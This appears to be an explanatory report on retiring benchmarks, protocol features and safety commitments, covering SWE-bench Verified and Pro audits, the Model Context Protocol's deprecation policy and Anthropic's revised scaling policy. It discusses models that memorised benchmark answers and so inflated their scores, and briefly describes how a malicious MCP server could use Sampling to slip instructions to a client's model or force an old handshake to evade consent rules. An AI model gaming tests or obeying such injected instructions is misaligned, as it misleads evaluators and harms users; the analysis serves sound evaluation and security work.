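The transition avoided serious disruption, but the ARRC estimates that the private sector spent billions of dollars and millions of hours on it. In the New York Fed's *Innovating for the Future, Heeding Lessons from the Past* (2023), the heads of the FCA and the New York Fed compared the transition to building new foundations under an existing house. They also worried about firms moving to new rates that shared LIBOR's faults. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, had just reviewed several such rates and found their underlying markets too thin, although the administrators and their auditors had vouched for the rates, as LIBOR's administrator once had for LIBOR.

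SOFR's retirement is better planned than LIBOR's was. ISDA's definitions list the replacements to use if SOFR ends, in order of priority: the rate the Federal Reserve recommends, another overnight rate, and the Federal Reserve's target for interest rates.

### Tests and thresholds named in AI laws and policies

AI laws and company policies also refer to measures that may stop being useful. A lab might promise extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a named test. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a figure known as a compute threshold.

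Such rules would benefit from fallback clauses that name either a second test or someone with the authority to choose one. The AI Act does something like the latter by letting the European Commission change the Act's threshold. A policy that fell back on a model's last recorded score would repeat the mistake in the floating-rate notes, because the developer could keep improving the model while its official score stayed the same.

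The clause also needs the right trigger. Many of the new LIBOR fallbacks applied once the regulator declared a rate unrepresentative, even if the administrator still published it. This kind of trigger matters more for AI tests, which seldom disappear. Anyone can still run the coding benchmark that OpenAI asked the industry to drop, so a clause that applied only when a test became unavailable might never take effect. Someone other than the developer should probably make the declaration, since a developer may prefer a test that its models pass.

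A multilateral amendment would save AI labs little paperwork, because six labs would need only 15 two-party agreements without it. It could still get them to adopt the same wording, with no lab bound before the others. But a lab's safety policy is usually a promise to the public, and the public would not sign the amendment. The labs also could not rely on a legislature to fill the gaps in a voluntary policy, as Congress did for bonds tied to LIBOR.

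The spread adjustment is much harder to copy. It can work for a compute threshold if only the method of counting changes. If a regulator had been counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two calculations, and decided to count them as one, it could halve the threshold and almost exactly the same models would stay above it. No such conversion exists between a compute threshold and a test of dangerous capabilities, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

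Scores on two safety tests may not be convertible either. Suppose the old test measures how often a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and the new one measures how often it admits its mistakes. Model X scores 80 on the old test and 50 on the new one, while model Y scores 60 and 70. The average score falls by 10 points, so a LIBOR-style spread would turn an old pass mark of 70 into a new one of 60. X would then pass the old test and fail the new one, while Y would do the opposite. LIBOR and SOFR were both interest rates and usually moved together, but these tests measure different behaviors and rank the two models in opposite order.

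A conversion error also does a different kind of harm in AI safety testing. In the loan example, the borrower gained the $960 that the lender lost, and both could accept a rough conversion that settled the matter. If a converted pass mark is too low, a dangerous model may reach people who had no part in the agreement. Running both tests on the same models for a while would show whether the scores rise and fall together. If they do, a conversion might be good enough for a chart of long-term trends, but a new pass mark needs fresh evidence about what score is safe.

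The FCA could keep LIBOR going for years while its replacements matured, first by persuading banks to keep submitting rates and then by calculating a synthetic rate by formula. If a safety test no longer measures anything useful and no comparable test exists, no formula can produce a synthetic score, so the fallback has to restrict how the model is used.

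## A coding benchmark that OpenAI asked the industry to drop

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of how well AI models write software, and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on 8 July after estimating that about 30 per cent of Pro's public tasks were broken. Leaving a benchmark is much easier than leaving LIBOR, since a lab only has to omit a line from its next report, but finding a replacement without the same faults proved harder.

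### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, someone had reported a bug or requested a feature, and a programmer had changed the code in response. A model gets the report or request and the code from before that change, and has to write its own change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has solved the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the model has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

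Some of these problems were unfair even to an excellent programmer. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models.

A model that can do a programmer's work unaided may also be able to find security holes or speed up AI research, so OpenAI tracks such abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. If a test marks correct answers wrong, a lab may underestimate its model and apply too few safeguards. The lab may also overestimate the model if it saw the answers in training. Verified had both faults, and nobody could assume that they cancelled out.

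### What the audit found

OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One of these came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description mentioned only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

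The 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500, not the 59.4 per cent reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, where unfair tests were most likely, so the 59.4 per cent rate probably does not apply to the other 362. Even so, 16.4 per cent is well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, had estimated for the whole set.

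OpenAI also suspected that models had been trained on the answers. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the project introduced it, so the model had probably learned about it in training.

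OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini recited the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how much contamination had raised any model's score.

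If all 82 flawed problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0 per cent in July, so it failed about 20 problems and must have passed at least 62 of the flawed ones. Some of those may have been very hard rather than impossible, but a model that passes so many probably learned some of the missing details in training.

### Who stopped and who carried on

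Anthropic kept reporting Verified scores for five months after OpenAI's request. It explained why in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies a new model). It cited OpenAI's concerns and acknowledged signs of memorisation in its own results. To measure the effect, it had a Claude model compare each solution with the original programmer's and estimate the probability that it was memorised. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspect problems, which at its main setting made up 8 to 15 per cent of each version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 percentage points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points on any version.

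This is good evidence that the new model was better than the old one, but not that 93.9 per cent was an accurate measure of its ability. It also does not address OpenAI's other complaint, about unfair tests. The method could miss a model that had memorised one crucial function name and worked out the rest itself.

Anthropic treated other contaminated tests similarly. It kept CharXiv, which has questions about scientific charts, because models did no worse on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals. It left out MMMU-Pro, which draws on exams and textbooks, because it could not easily write equivalent questions and so could not tell how much contamination affected scores. Anthropic seems to have been willing to keep a contaminated test as long as it could estimate that effect.

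In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 referred readers back to the April analysis. It also announced that the company planned to stop reporting GPQA Diamond, a science test on which models had little room left to improve, but it announced no such plan for Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 omitted Verified from the summary table but gave the score in the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 left it out entirely, without explanation. All four cards reported scores on Pro.

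| System card | Claude model | Verified | Pro | OpenAI model listed for comparison, on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | GPT-5.4: 57.7% |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | 95% | 80% | GPT-5.5: 58.6% |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64.6% |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 81.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64.6% |

OpenAI's withdrawal may have contributed to this. The June card left GPT-5.5's Verified score blank, and a benchmark is less useful to a lab once its competitors have stopped using it. The network effect that keeps a benchmark in use can therefore also speed its decline. But a score of 96 per cent already left little to measure.

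Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" but still publishes results. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization uses 484 of the 500 problems and deletes each project's later history so that models cannot look up the solution. Eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI released a major upgrade of its setup that raised scores significantly. It gave the upgrade a new version number and removed older results from its default graph so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for progress in the models.

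### The replacement had the same fault

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and many require larger changes than those in Verified. In February OpenAI checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. But OpenAI did not report any audit of whether Pro's tests were fair, although unfair tests were half of its case against Verified. Unfair tests were a predictable weakness because Pro's tasks also came from the history of real projects, whose programmers had written the tests to check one particular change rather than every correct way of making it.

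Other organisations followed OpenAI's advice or came to the same conclusion. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, which required 2.3 terabytes of software images. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that models could find the solutions in a project's history or on the internet, so the group had to write its own fixes for this before it could trust the results.

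CAIS also found that scores depended heavily on the *scaffold*, the software through which a model runs commands. The companies reported scores on Pro of 57.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 53.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both models on the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored higher, with 56.7 per cent to GPT-5.4's 50.5. Scores that two labs report on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

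The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm did so because some models had copied solutions from project histories, the problem CAIS had tried to fix.

In July OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. Some tests were too strict, such as a hidden test that expected two spaces where the description called for one. Others were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The true share of broken tasks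 may be higher, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no such review.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem in February with much less work. If 30 per cent of tasks are broken, a careful review of 20 chosen at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least two broken ones. That would have justified a larger audit before anyone switched to the replacement, although it would not have given a precise error rate. A replacement benchmark should at least have to pass the checks that the old one failed.

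This time OpenAI named no successor, and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. One candidate is DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis adopted in place of Pro. All 113 of its tasks were written from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. But Anthropic reports in its September card that DeepSWE's hidden tests, too, often fit one reference solution and reject others that are just as good. Keeping the tasks private would protect better against contamination, but would also prevent outsiders from finding faults like those in Pro.

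The labs probably had only a small gap in protection, because they run many coding tests at once. A safety policy that relied on Verified alone would have had a larger gap.

### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

OpenAI could have drawn on a procedure published seven months before its February announcement. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed criteria for deciding when a benchmark should go and steps for removing it. They use "deprecation" for the whole process of retirement, not only the notice. Their seven criteria are:

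- *saturation*, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models;
- *contamination*, when models have memorised the test material;
- *statistical bias*, such as a test with so few dangerous examples that a model can do well by calling everything safe;
- a high rate of errors in the questions or answers;
- *task obsolescence*, when the task no longer matters or models have effectively solved it;
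- *invalidated assumptions*, when the test no longer resembles the way people use models;
- *semantic drift*, when the meaning of the questions or labels has changed since someone wrote them.

The paper sets no numerical thresholds and compares the criteria to case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. Verified had a high error rate, was contaminated, and was arguably close to saturation.

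Partial retirement means correcting or removing the faulty parts and keeping the rest under a new version number. OpenAI could have removed the 82 flawed problems, but that would not have fixed contamination, and the remaining test might have been too easy. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, or about 404 problems. If none of those were among the 82, the same model would have scored 97 per cent on the remaining 418. OpenAI therefore had a good case for retiring the benchmark fully for frontier models, although a corrected version might still have been useful for weaker ones.

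The procedure has three stages. In the *assessment*, the benchmark's developers or an outside body examine the evidence, and independent experts review the decision. The *report* includes the reasons, a timetable, any alternative, and guidance on interpreting old scores. *Notification* means marking the benchmark as retired wherever people find it and contacting the users who depend on it most. Anyone who disagrees with an outside body's decision should be able to appeal to a named contact, get an answer by a set date, and propose partial retirement instead. The table compares this procedure with what OpenAI announced.

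| Step | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Clear instruction to users | Stop reporting scores | Examine results carefully; recommendation withdrawn |
| Timetable | None; OpenAI had already stopped | None |
| Alternative | Pro | None |
| How to interpret old scores | General warning | General warning |
| Independent review board or appeal | None announced | None announced |

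The lack of an appeal mattered more for Pro. OpenAI had created Verified and could reasonably retire it, but Pro belonged to Scale AI, so OpenAI was judging another company's product while competing with the other labs. The instruction was also less clear, because OpenAI stopped recommending Pro but did not explicitly ask others to stop using it. Anthropic was therefore not ignoring a request when it reported a Pro score in September.

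A timetable would have made old scores easier to compare with new ones. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a fictional notice that retires most of the original SWE-bench six months after the announcement. If labs had reported both Verified and Pro for a fixed period, readers could have compared the two. Anthropic in effect did this on its own by reporting both in its June card. The models that did better on Verified also did better on Pro, from Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.6 per cent on Verified and 54.2 on Pro) through Claude Opus 4.8 (88.6 and 69.2) to Fable 5 (95 and 80). But this is weak evidence that either test was accurate, because tests built in the same way can share the same errors.

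The fictional notice also names SWE-bench Verified as an alternative. Three months after the notice would have taken effect, OpenAI retired Verified too. The procedure requires evidence against the old test but does not explicitly require the alternative to pass the same assessment. Adding that requirement would probably have helped more in this case than any other change.

San Joaquin and colleagues also want public bodies to keep official lists of retired benchmarks. In the European Union, the AI Office could list the dangerous-capability tests that developers should no longer rely on, and require companies to update their published model reports by a deadline. They even suggest that regulators or industry groups could block access to models whose developers use retired tests. Whoever kept the list would then have as much power as the browser makers. Blocking access seems excessive when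 a company cites a retired coding score in a product announcement, but more reasonable when a lab cites a discredited test as evidence that a model cannot help to make weapons.

### Was OpenAI dropping tests that its rivals led?

San Joaquin and colleagues warn that labs have little reason to retire benchmarks that make their own models look good. Conversely, a lab has good reason to attack tests on which it is losing. When OpenAI dropped Verified, The Decoder pointed to a "possible strategic angle", since contamination can inflate the scores of rivals, especially developers of open-source models.

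The history of Pro partly supports this suspicion. In Anthropic's April table, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the test that OpenAI had recommended. By June, Claude Fable 5 was more than 21 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation the next month. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

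However, the evidence of flaws does not depend on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI named specific problems in Verified that anyone can inspect, and began with contamination in its own model. Anthropic found signs of memorisation in both tests. CAIS and Artificial Analysis had reported another serious weakness in Pro before OpenAI's audit. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, found that Mythos Preview stood out most on Pro, where it was about three months ahead of the trend, but raised possible memorisation as a concern. Retracting a recommendation after less than five months was also embarrassing for OpenAI.

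Commercial interest may still have influenced which test OpenAI audited and when. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, and kept Pro at the top of its summary tables while its models were well ahead. The flaws were real regardless of either company's motives, but it is unclear how much of Anthropic's lead came from them. In the July table, Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.4 points, or about 113 tasks, and OpenAI's reviewers had found at least 200 broken tasks. In principle, the broken tasks could account for all of the lead or none of it. Either company could have helped settle this by publishing every model's score on only the sound tasks.

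An audit schedule set in advance would make such suspicions easier to dismiss. Labs could agree, for example, that an independent group will audit any major benchmark once a model scores above 70 per cent. Pro would have been due for an audit by April, when Mythos Preview scored 77.8, and no lab would have had to decide when to audit it.

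## Removing features from the Model Context Protocol

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, the labs had no agreed rules for retiring a shared test. In a July 2026 release, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted rules for removing features from the protocol, which require twelve months' notice. In the same release, they removed the exchange that had opened every MCP connection until then, without giving that notice.

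### How MCP works and who controls it

MCP connects a *host*, the application a person uses (such as a chatbot or coding assistant), to *servers* that offer tools. A tool might search a company's files or send an email. Software inside the host, called the *client*, fetches each server's list of tools for the model, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, took over stewardship in December 2025, according to Forkast. A group of Core Maintainers decides on changes, and the Lead Maintainers can veto its decisions.

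MCP's authorisation rules govern which accounts and data an agent can reach. Typically a person signs in through a browser and approves the access. Users must also consent to what tools do, but *ProdPilot* (2026), which describes an MCP system for deploying AI-written software, notes that each client determines when to request that consent. Other rules limit what a server may request mid-task, such as the user's confirmation before deleting files. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap acknowledges that authorisation is still designed for situations where someone is present to give consent, although agents increasingly act for users who are absent.

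### Removals before there was a policy

In March 2025 the maintainers deprecated HTTP+SSE, an early method of carrying MCP messages over the web, but gave no date for its removal. People later asked when it would be removed, but no policy covered this. The same version of MCP introduced batching, which let software send several requests in one message. The next version removed it twelve weeks later, with no deprecation period. Companies that had adopted batching promptly had wasted work that slower adopters avoided.

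The maintainers had also labelled some options "soft-deprecated" without explaining how that differed from "deprecated". At a meeting in New York in March 2026, large companies that build on MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". The maintainers agreed to write a formal policy.

### The 2026 policy

The Model Context Protocol's policy for removing features, set out in a proposal known as SEP-2596, classifies every feature as Active, Deprecated or Removed. To deprecate a feature, someone submits a proposal that gives the reasons, explains how users can migrate and sets a notice period of at least twelve months. If the proposal names a replacement, the replacement must be Active in the version that announces the deprecation, so users never have to move to a draft. However, the replacement can be new in that version, so users may be among the first to try it.

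The notice period starts when that version comes out, not when the maintainers approve the proposal. Twelve months covers two of the planned six-month release cycles, one for software kits to support the change and one for everyone else to adopt it. The Core Maintainers may then delete the feature from a new version, after checking that its replacement is still Active. They do not need a second proposal, although they said they would when they announced a candidate version in May.

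The four main software development kits (SDKs), for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, must mark each deprecated feature in their next release and should display a warning when a program uses it. An SDK that persistently fails to mark deprecated features can lose its top-tier status.

The Model Context Protocol policy page is looser than the proposal. The proposal allowed deprecation if a feature had a substitute, posed a risk that nobody could fix in place, or had too few users to justify its upkeep. The policy page adds any other reason the Core Maintainers consider appropriate and drops the check that the replacement is still Active.

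A public Model Context Protocol registry lists what is due to go. These are its main entries:

| Feature | Purpose | Deprecated | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders to work in | July 2026 | First version on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Sampling | Lets a server use the client's AI model | July 2026 | Same |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | July 2026 | Same |
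| Dynamic Client Registration | Lets a client register itself with a login service | July 2026 | Same |
| HTTP+SSE | Carries messages over the web | March 2025 | Three months after the policy became final |

The maintainers plan to release new versions on 30 March 2027 and in September 2027, so the four features deprecated in July will probably stay until at least September, fourteen months after their deprecation. They could remove HTTP+SSE in March, because its three months ran out by the end of October. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement promised it a "year-long offramp", which would last until July 2027. A company that relied on the announcement could lose HTTP+SSE four months earlier than it expected. By late November the maintainers had not removed anything under the policy.

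The notice period can shrink to ninety days for an active security risk, which requires a published security advisory or documented real attacks, and a flaw that can't be fixed in place. Removal could still take much longer, because features change state only when a new version comes out. If someone discovered such a flaw in an Active feature in April 2027, just after the March release, the normal schedule would have the maintainers deprecate the feature in September and remove it in March 2028, eleven months after the discovery. They could get close to ninety days only by issuing extra versions.

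### What changed in July 2026

Until July, a client opened a connection to a server with a *handshake*, in which the two agreed on a version of MCP and exchanged lists of the optional features they supported. The server could then assign a session number, which the client attached to every later request. A large service runs many copies of its server, so it had to send each client back to the same copy or have all the copies share a record of every session. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed putting the version and the client's features in every request instead, so that any copy could answer.

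Sessions had never worked consistently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) found that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program. A server that stored a shopping basket in the session could therefore lose it before the next call, or share it among unrelated conversations. Caitie McCaffrey, a Core Maintainer at Microsoft, told the MCP company Arcade that 40 to 50 per cent of the messages on Microsoft's servers were overhead, and that about 90 per cent of uses did not need sessions.

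A server that needs to remember a basket now gives it an identifier, which the model includes in later requests. Identifiers end up in chat histories, and on a server without a login, anyone who obtains one can use it. Alexander recommends making identifiers hard to guess and letting them expire, but this is not binding. The people who write servers are therefore now responsible for some of the security.

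Other changes made MCP stricter. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from that user's client, a limit that earlier versions only recommended. Clients may not reuse credentials from one login service with another. They must also check which service issued a login code, so that a malicious service can't trick them into handing over an honest service's code. But the check works only if the honest service includes its name in the response, which the new version recommends but doesn't require. The maintainers expect a future version to have clients reject responses without a name.

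In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argues that few clients or servers used Roots, few clients supported Sampling, and ordinary logging tools work better than Logging. Servers could ignore Roots, even though it looked like a boundary around the user's files. Sampling is the most serious security risk of the three, because a malicious server could use it to slip instructions to the client's model or extract data. It was also hard to build, partly because a person had to approve the requests.

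Servers that need a model can call one directly, but noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes that whoever builds the server then has to pay for the model. Van Gent expects removal to improve security overall. Removal will protect the client's own model, but the client will no longer see what a server sends to a model, so it cannot ask the user for approval.

### Why the handshake got no notice period

The maintainers removed the handshake and sessions without deprecating them first. They published the candidate version about ten weeks before the release and explained that the change needed a "clean break", which they did not intend to make often. Alexander had a good reason for not keeping sessions as an option. If any server might change its tools between sessions, a client has to fetch every server's tool list again for each session, even though most lists never change.

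The clean break also undermined the notice period for other features. Van Gent's proposal promised that Roots and Logging would keep working unchanged during that period, but the Model Context Protocol list of changes shows that the same release removed the message for setting the level of detail in logs and the message that told a server when the user's folders had changed. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide to the Python SDK, warns that existing calls to Sampling and Roots fail on connections that use the new version, because servers can no longer initiate requests. Servers can still use both features on those connections if their developers rewrite the calls. When planners promise to keep a feature for a year, they should check that nothing else in the same release breaks it.

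Existing software kept working mainly because the old protocol versions still worked, and MCP has set no date for retiring them. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) explains that a server or client can support both the old handshake and the new requests. A connection fails only if one side supports only the old method and the other supports only the new one. A team can also run a new route beside the old one and move its features across gradually, as InfoQ (2026) describes.

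Updating an SDK does not always switch a client to the new protocol version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client built with the updated TypeScript SDK still opens with the old handshake unless its programmer chooses otherwise. The Python SDK uses the new protocol version by default.

### How many servers still run older versions

Some large companies, including GitHub, Cloudflare and Amazon, supported the new version within days of its release, but most servers did not. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* overstated adoption when it concluded that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 servers at random from MCP's official registry and sent each an old-style and a new-style opening request, once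 in October and once in November.

| Response | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old method only | 499 | 400 |
| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New method only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among the servers that revealed which methods they supported, the share with only the old one fell from 79.7 to 72.9 per cent, partly because old servers went offline, including 46 on a single host. Of the 422 old-only servers that gave usable responses both times, 27 (6.4 per cent) had added the new method. Seventeen of these may already have had it, because in October they required a login before answering the new-style request. When Wang and colleagues excluded every server that had required a login, 10 of the remaining 386 (2.6 per cent) had added the new method. None of the 422 had dropped the old one.

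One month of data is limited evidence for a projection. But if 6.4 per cent of the servers that support only the old method added the new one each month, about half of them would still support only the old method in September 2027. At 2.6 per cent a month, about three-quarters would.

The installed base of the old method is also still growing. At least 581 of the 1,000 servers joined the registry after late August, when the new version had been out for about a month. Even if all the others were old-only in October, at least 80 of the 499 old-only servers must have joined after late August. When the payment card industry postponed its TLS deadline, it avoided this problem by banning the old versions in new systems. MCP discourages new software from adopting features on its deprecated list, which does not include the old handshake.

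Many servers are more than one version behind. The November survey requested the version from November 2025, and 185 (35 per cent) of the 523 servers that completed the old handshake replied with an earlier one. Seventeen were still on the original version from 2024.

These figures count servers rather than traffic, and a few large services may handle most of the traffic. Traffic is also growing fast. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls as in January. The survey also lacks version data for most of the servers that require a login, and these probably include many that hold private data.

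### Gaps in the policy

The proposal allows the maintainers to deprecate a feature that hardly anyone uses, but they have no shared data on use and rely on the judgement of the people who maintain the SDKs. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, does publish figures on the clients that connect to its servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Better data would help even more with removal, when the maintainers have to judge who would lose service.

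MCP also has no way to send a deprecation warning over the connection. The SDKs warn programmers, and the Python SDK's developers chose a type of warning that appears by default because people tend to miss the usual kind. A programmer who neither uses an official SDK nor reads the list of changes may learn of a removal only when something breaks. The proposal suggests servers could include a warning in their responses but leaves this to a later change in the standard.

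Even people who use an SDK could miss the warning period. Suppose an SDK supports only the latest version of MCP, and a company updates its copy in June 2026 and again in October 2027. The first copy predates the deprecation of Sampling. If the maintainers remove Sampling in September 2027, the second copy no longer contains it, so the company never sees a warning. The proposal recommends a separate rule that the main SDKs support every version from at least the past twelve months.

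The policy does not cover changes that individual servers make. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 21,643 MCP servers and found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised, often silently. Servers that changed silently had three times the odds of a serious security finding. A user may have approved a tool that now does something else, even though the consent rules have not changed.

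### Is twelve months too long to keep a weak safeguard?

A year's notice is sensible for ordinary features, because companies that expect updates to break their software tend to put them off and may miss security fixes. The maintainers are giving Sampling the same notice even though their proposal describes it as a security risk. A known weakness does not qualify a feature for faster removal without an advisory or evidence of attacks. For a safeguard, it would be better to let the maintainers shorten the notice once a tested replacement is available and they have good evidence that the safeguard is weak.

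Even then, removal would have less effect than browser makers had when they dropped old versions of TLS. A feature marked Removed is only left out of new versions of the standard, so SDKs can keep supporting it, and so can anyone who stays on an old version.

Hosts can act before the notice period ends, because it restricts what the maintainers may delete and does not require hosts to keep a risky feature on. A server may not rely on a feature that the client has not declared, so a host that considers Sampling too dangerous can stop offering it. If the makers of the most popular hosts turned Sampling off, most users would be protected long before September 2027.

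Clients could not refuse the old handshake so easily, because they would lose contact with nearly three-quarters of the servers whose methods Wang and colleagues could identify. Wang and colleagues advise clients that need to reach many servers to keep supporting it. This allows a downgrade, in which a malicious server answers only the old handshake to avoid the new ban on questions that do not arise from a user's request. A host can enforce the ban by ignoring such questions on old connections too. It can also check who issued a login code, whichever version the server uses. Hosts need to accept old-style messages for now, but they can apply most of the new safety rules to them.

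## How Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, and what other labs did

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The replacement policy took effect the day the company published it, whereas features of the Model Context Protocol normally get at least a year's notice. The change broke no software, but the promise did have users of a kind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on it when making important decisions.

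The promise was part of a *frontier safety policy*, in which a developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Such a policy sets *capability thresholds*, like the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for these abilities, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

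### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, in line with a framework from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. When it announced the 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

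Governments then began to require these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks. In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Signatories that change their framework must record how and why, and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

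SB 53 lets a developer adopt a weaker policy as long as it explains the change. Because the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, it may encourage them to make vague promises. The EU Code is stricter. Its signatories, including Anthropic, agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they largely write their own criteria for that judgement. Anthropic addresses these legal requirements partly through a separate compliance framework, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause, does not necessarily change the framework that the law enforces.

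### The policy before February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last to include the promise to pause. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having passed it and apply the required safeguards, or temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could do neither, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not protect them from theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough.

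These rules were detailed only up to ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels, which the company first applied in May 2025. It had left the higher levels largely undefined. It had also loosened the policy in smaller ways. Anthropic, which keeps a public log of changes, reports that it once completed a round of tests three days late, and that in October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Each change had a published reason, and none attracted as much attention as the 2026 change.

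### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company uses the industry recommendations to guide its own work but does not commit to following them if its rivals do not. The table compares the main clauses.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
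|---|---|---|
| Proceeding without adequate safeguards | Forbidden | Left to the company's judgement of risks and benefits, with a delay promised in two situations |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its requirements if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic's own plans no longer depend on rivals, but are less demanding than its industry recommendations |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards for each threshold | Frontier Safety Roadmap, with public but non-binding goals |
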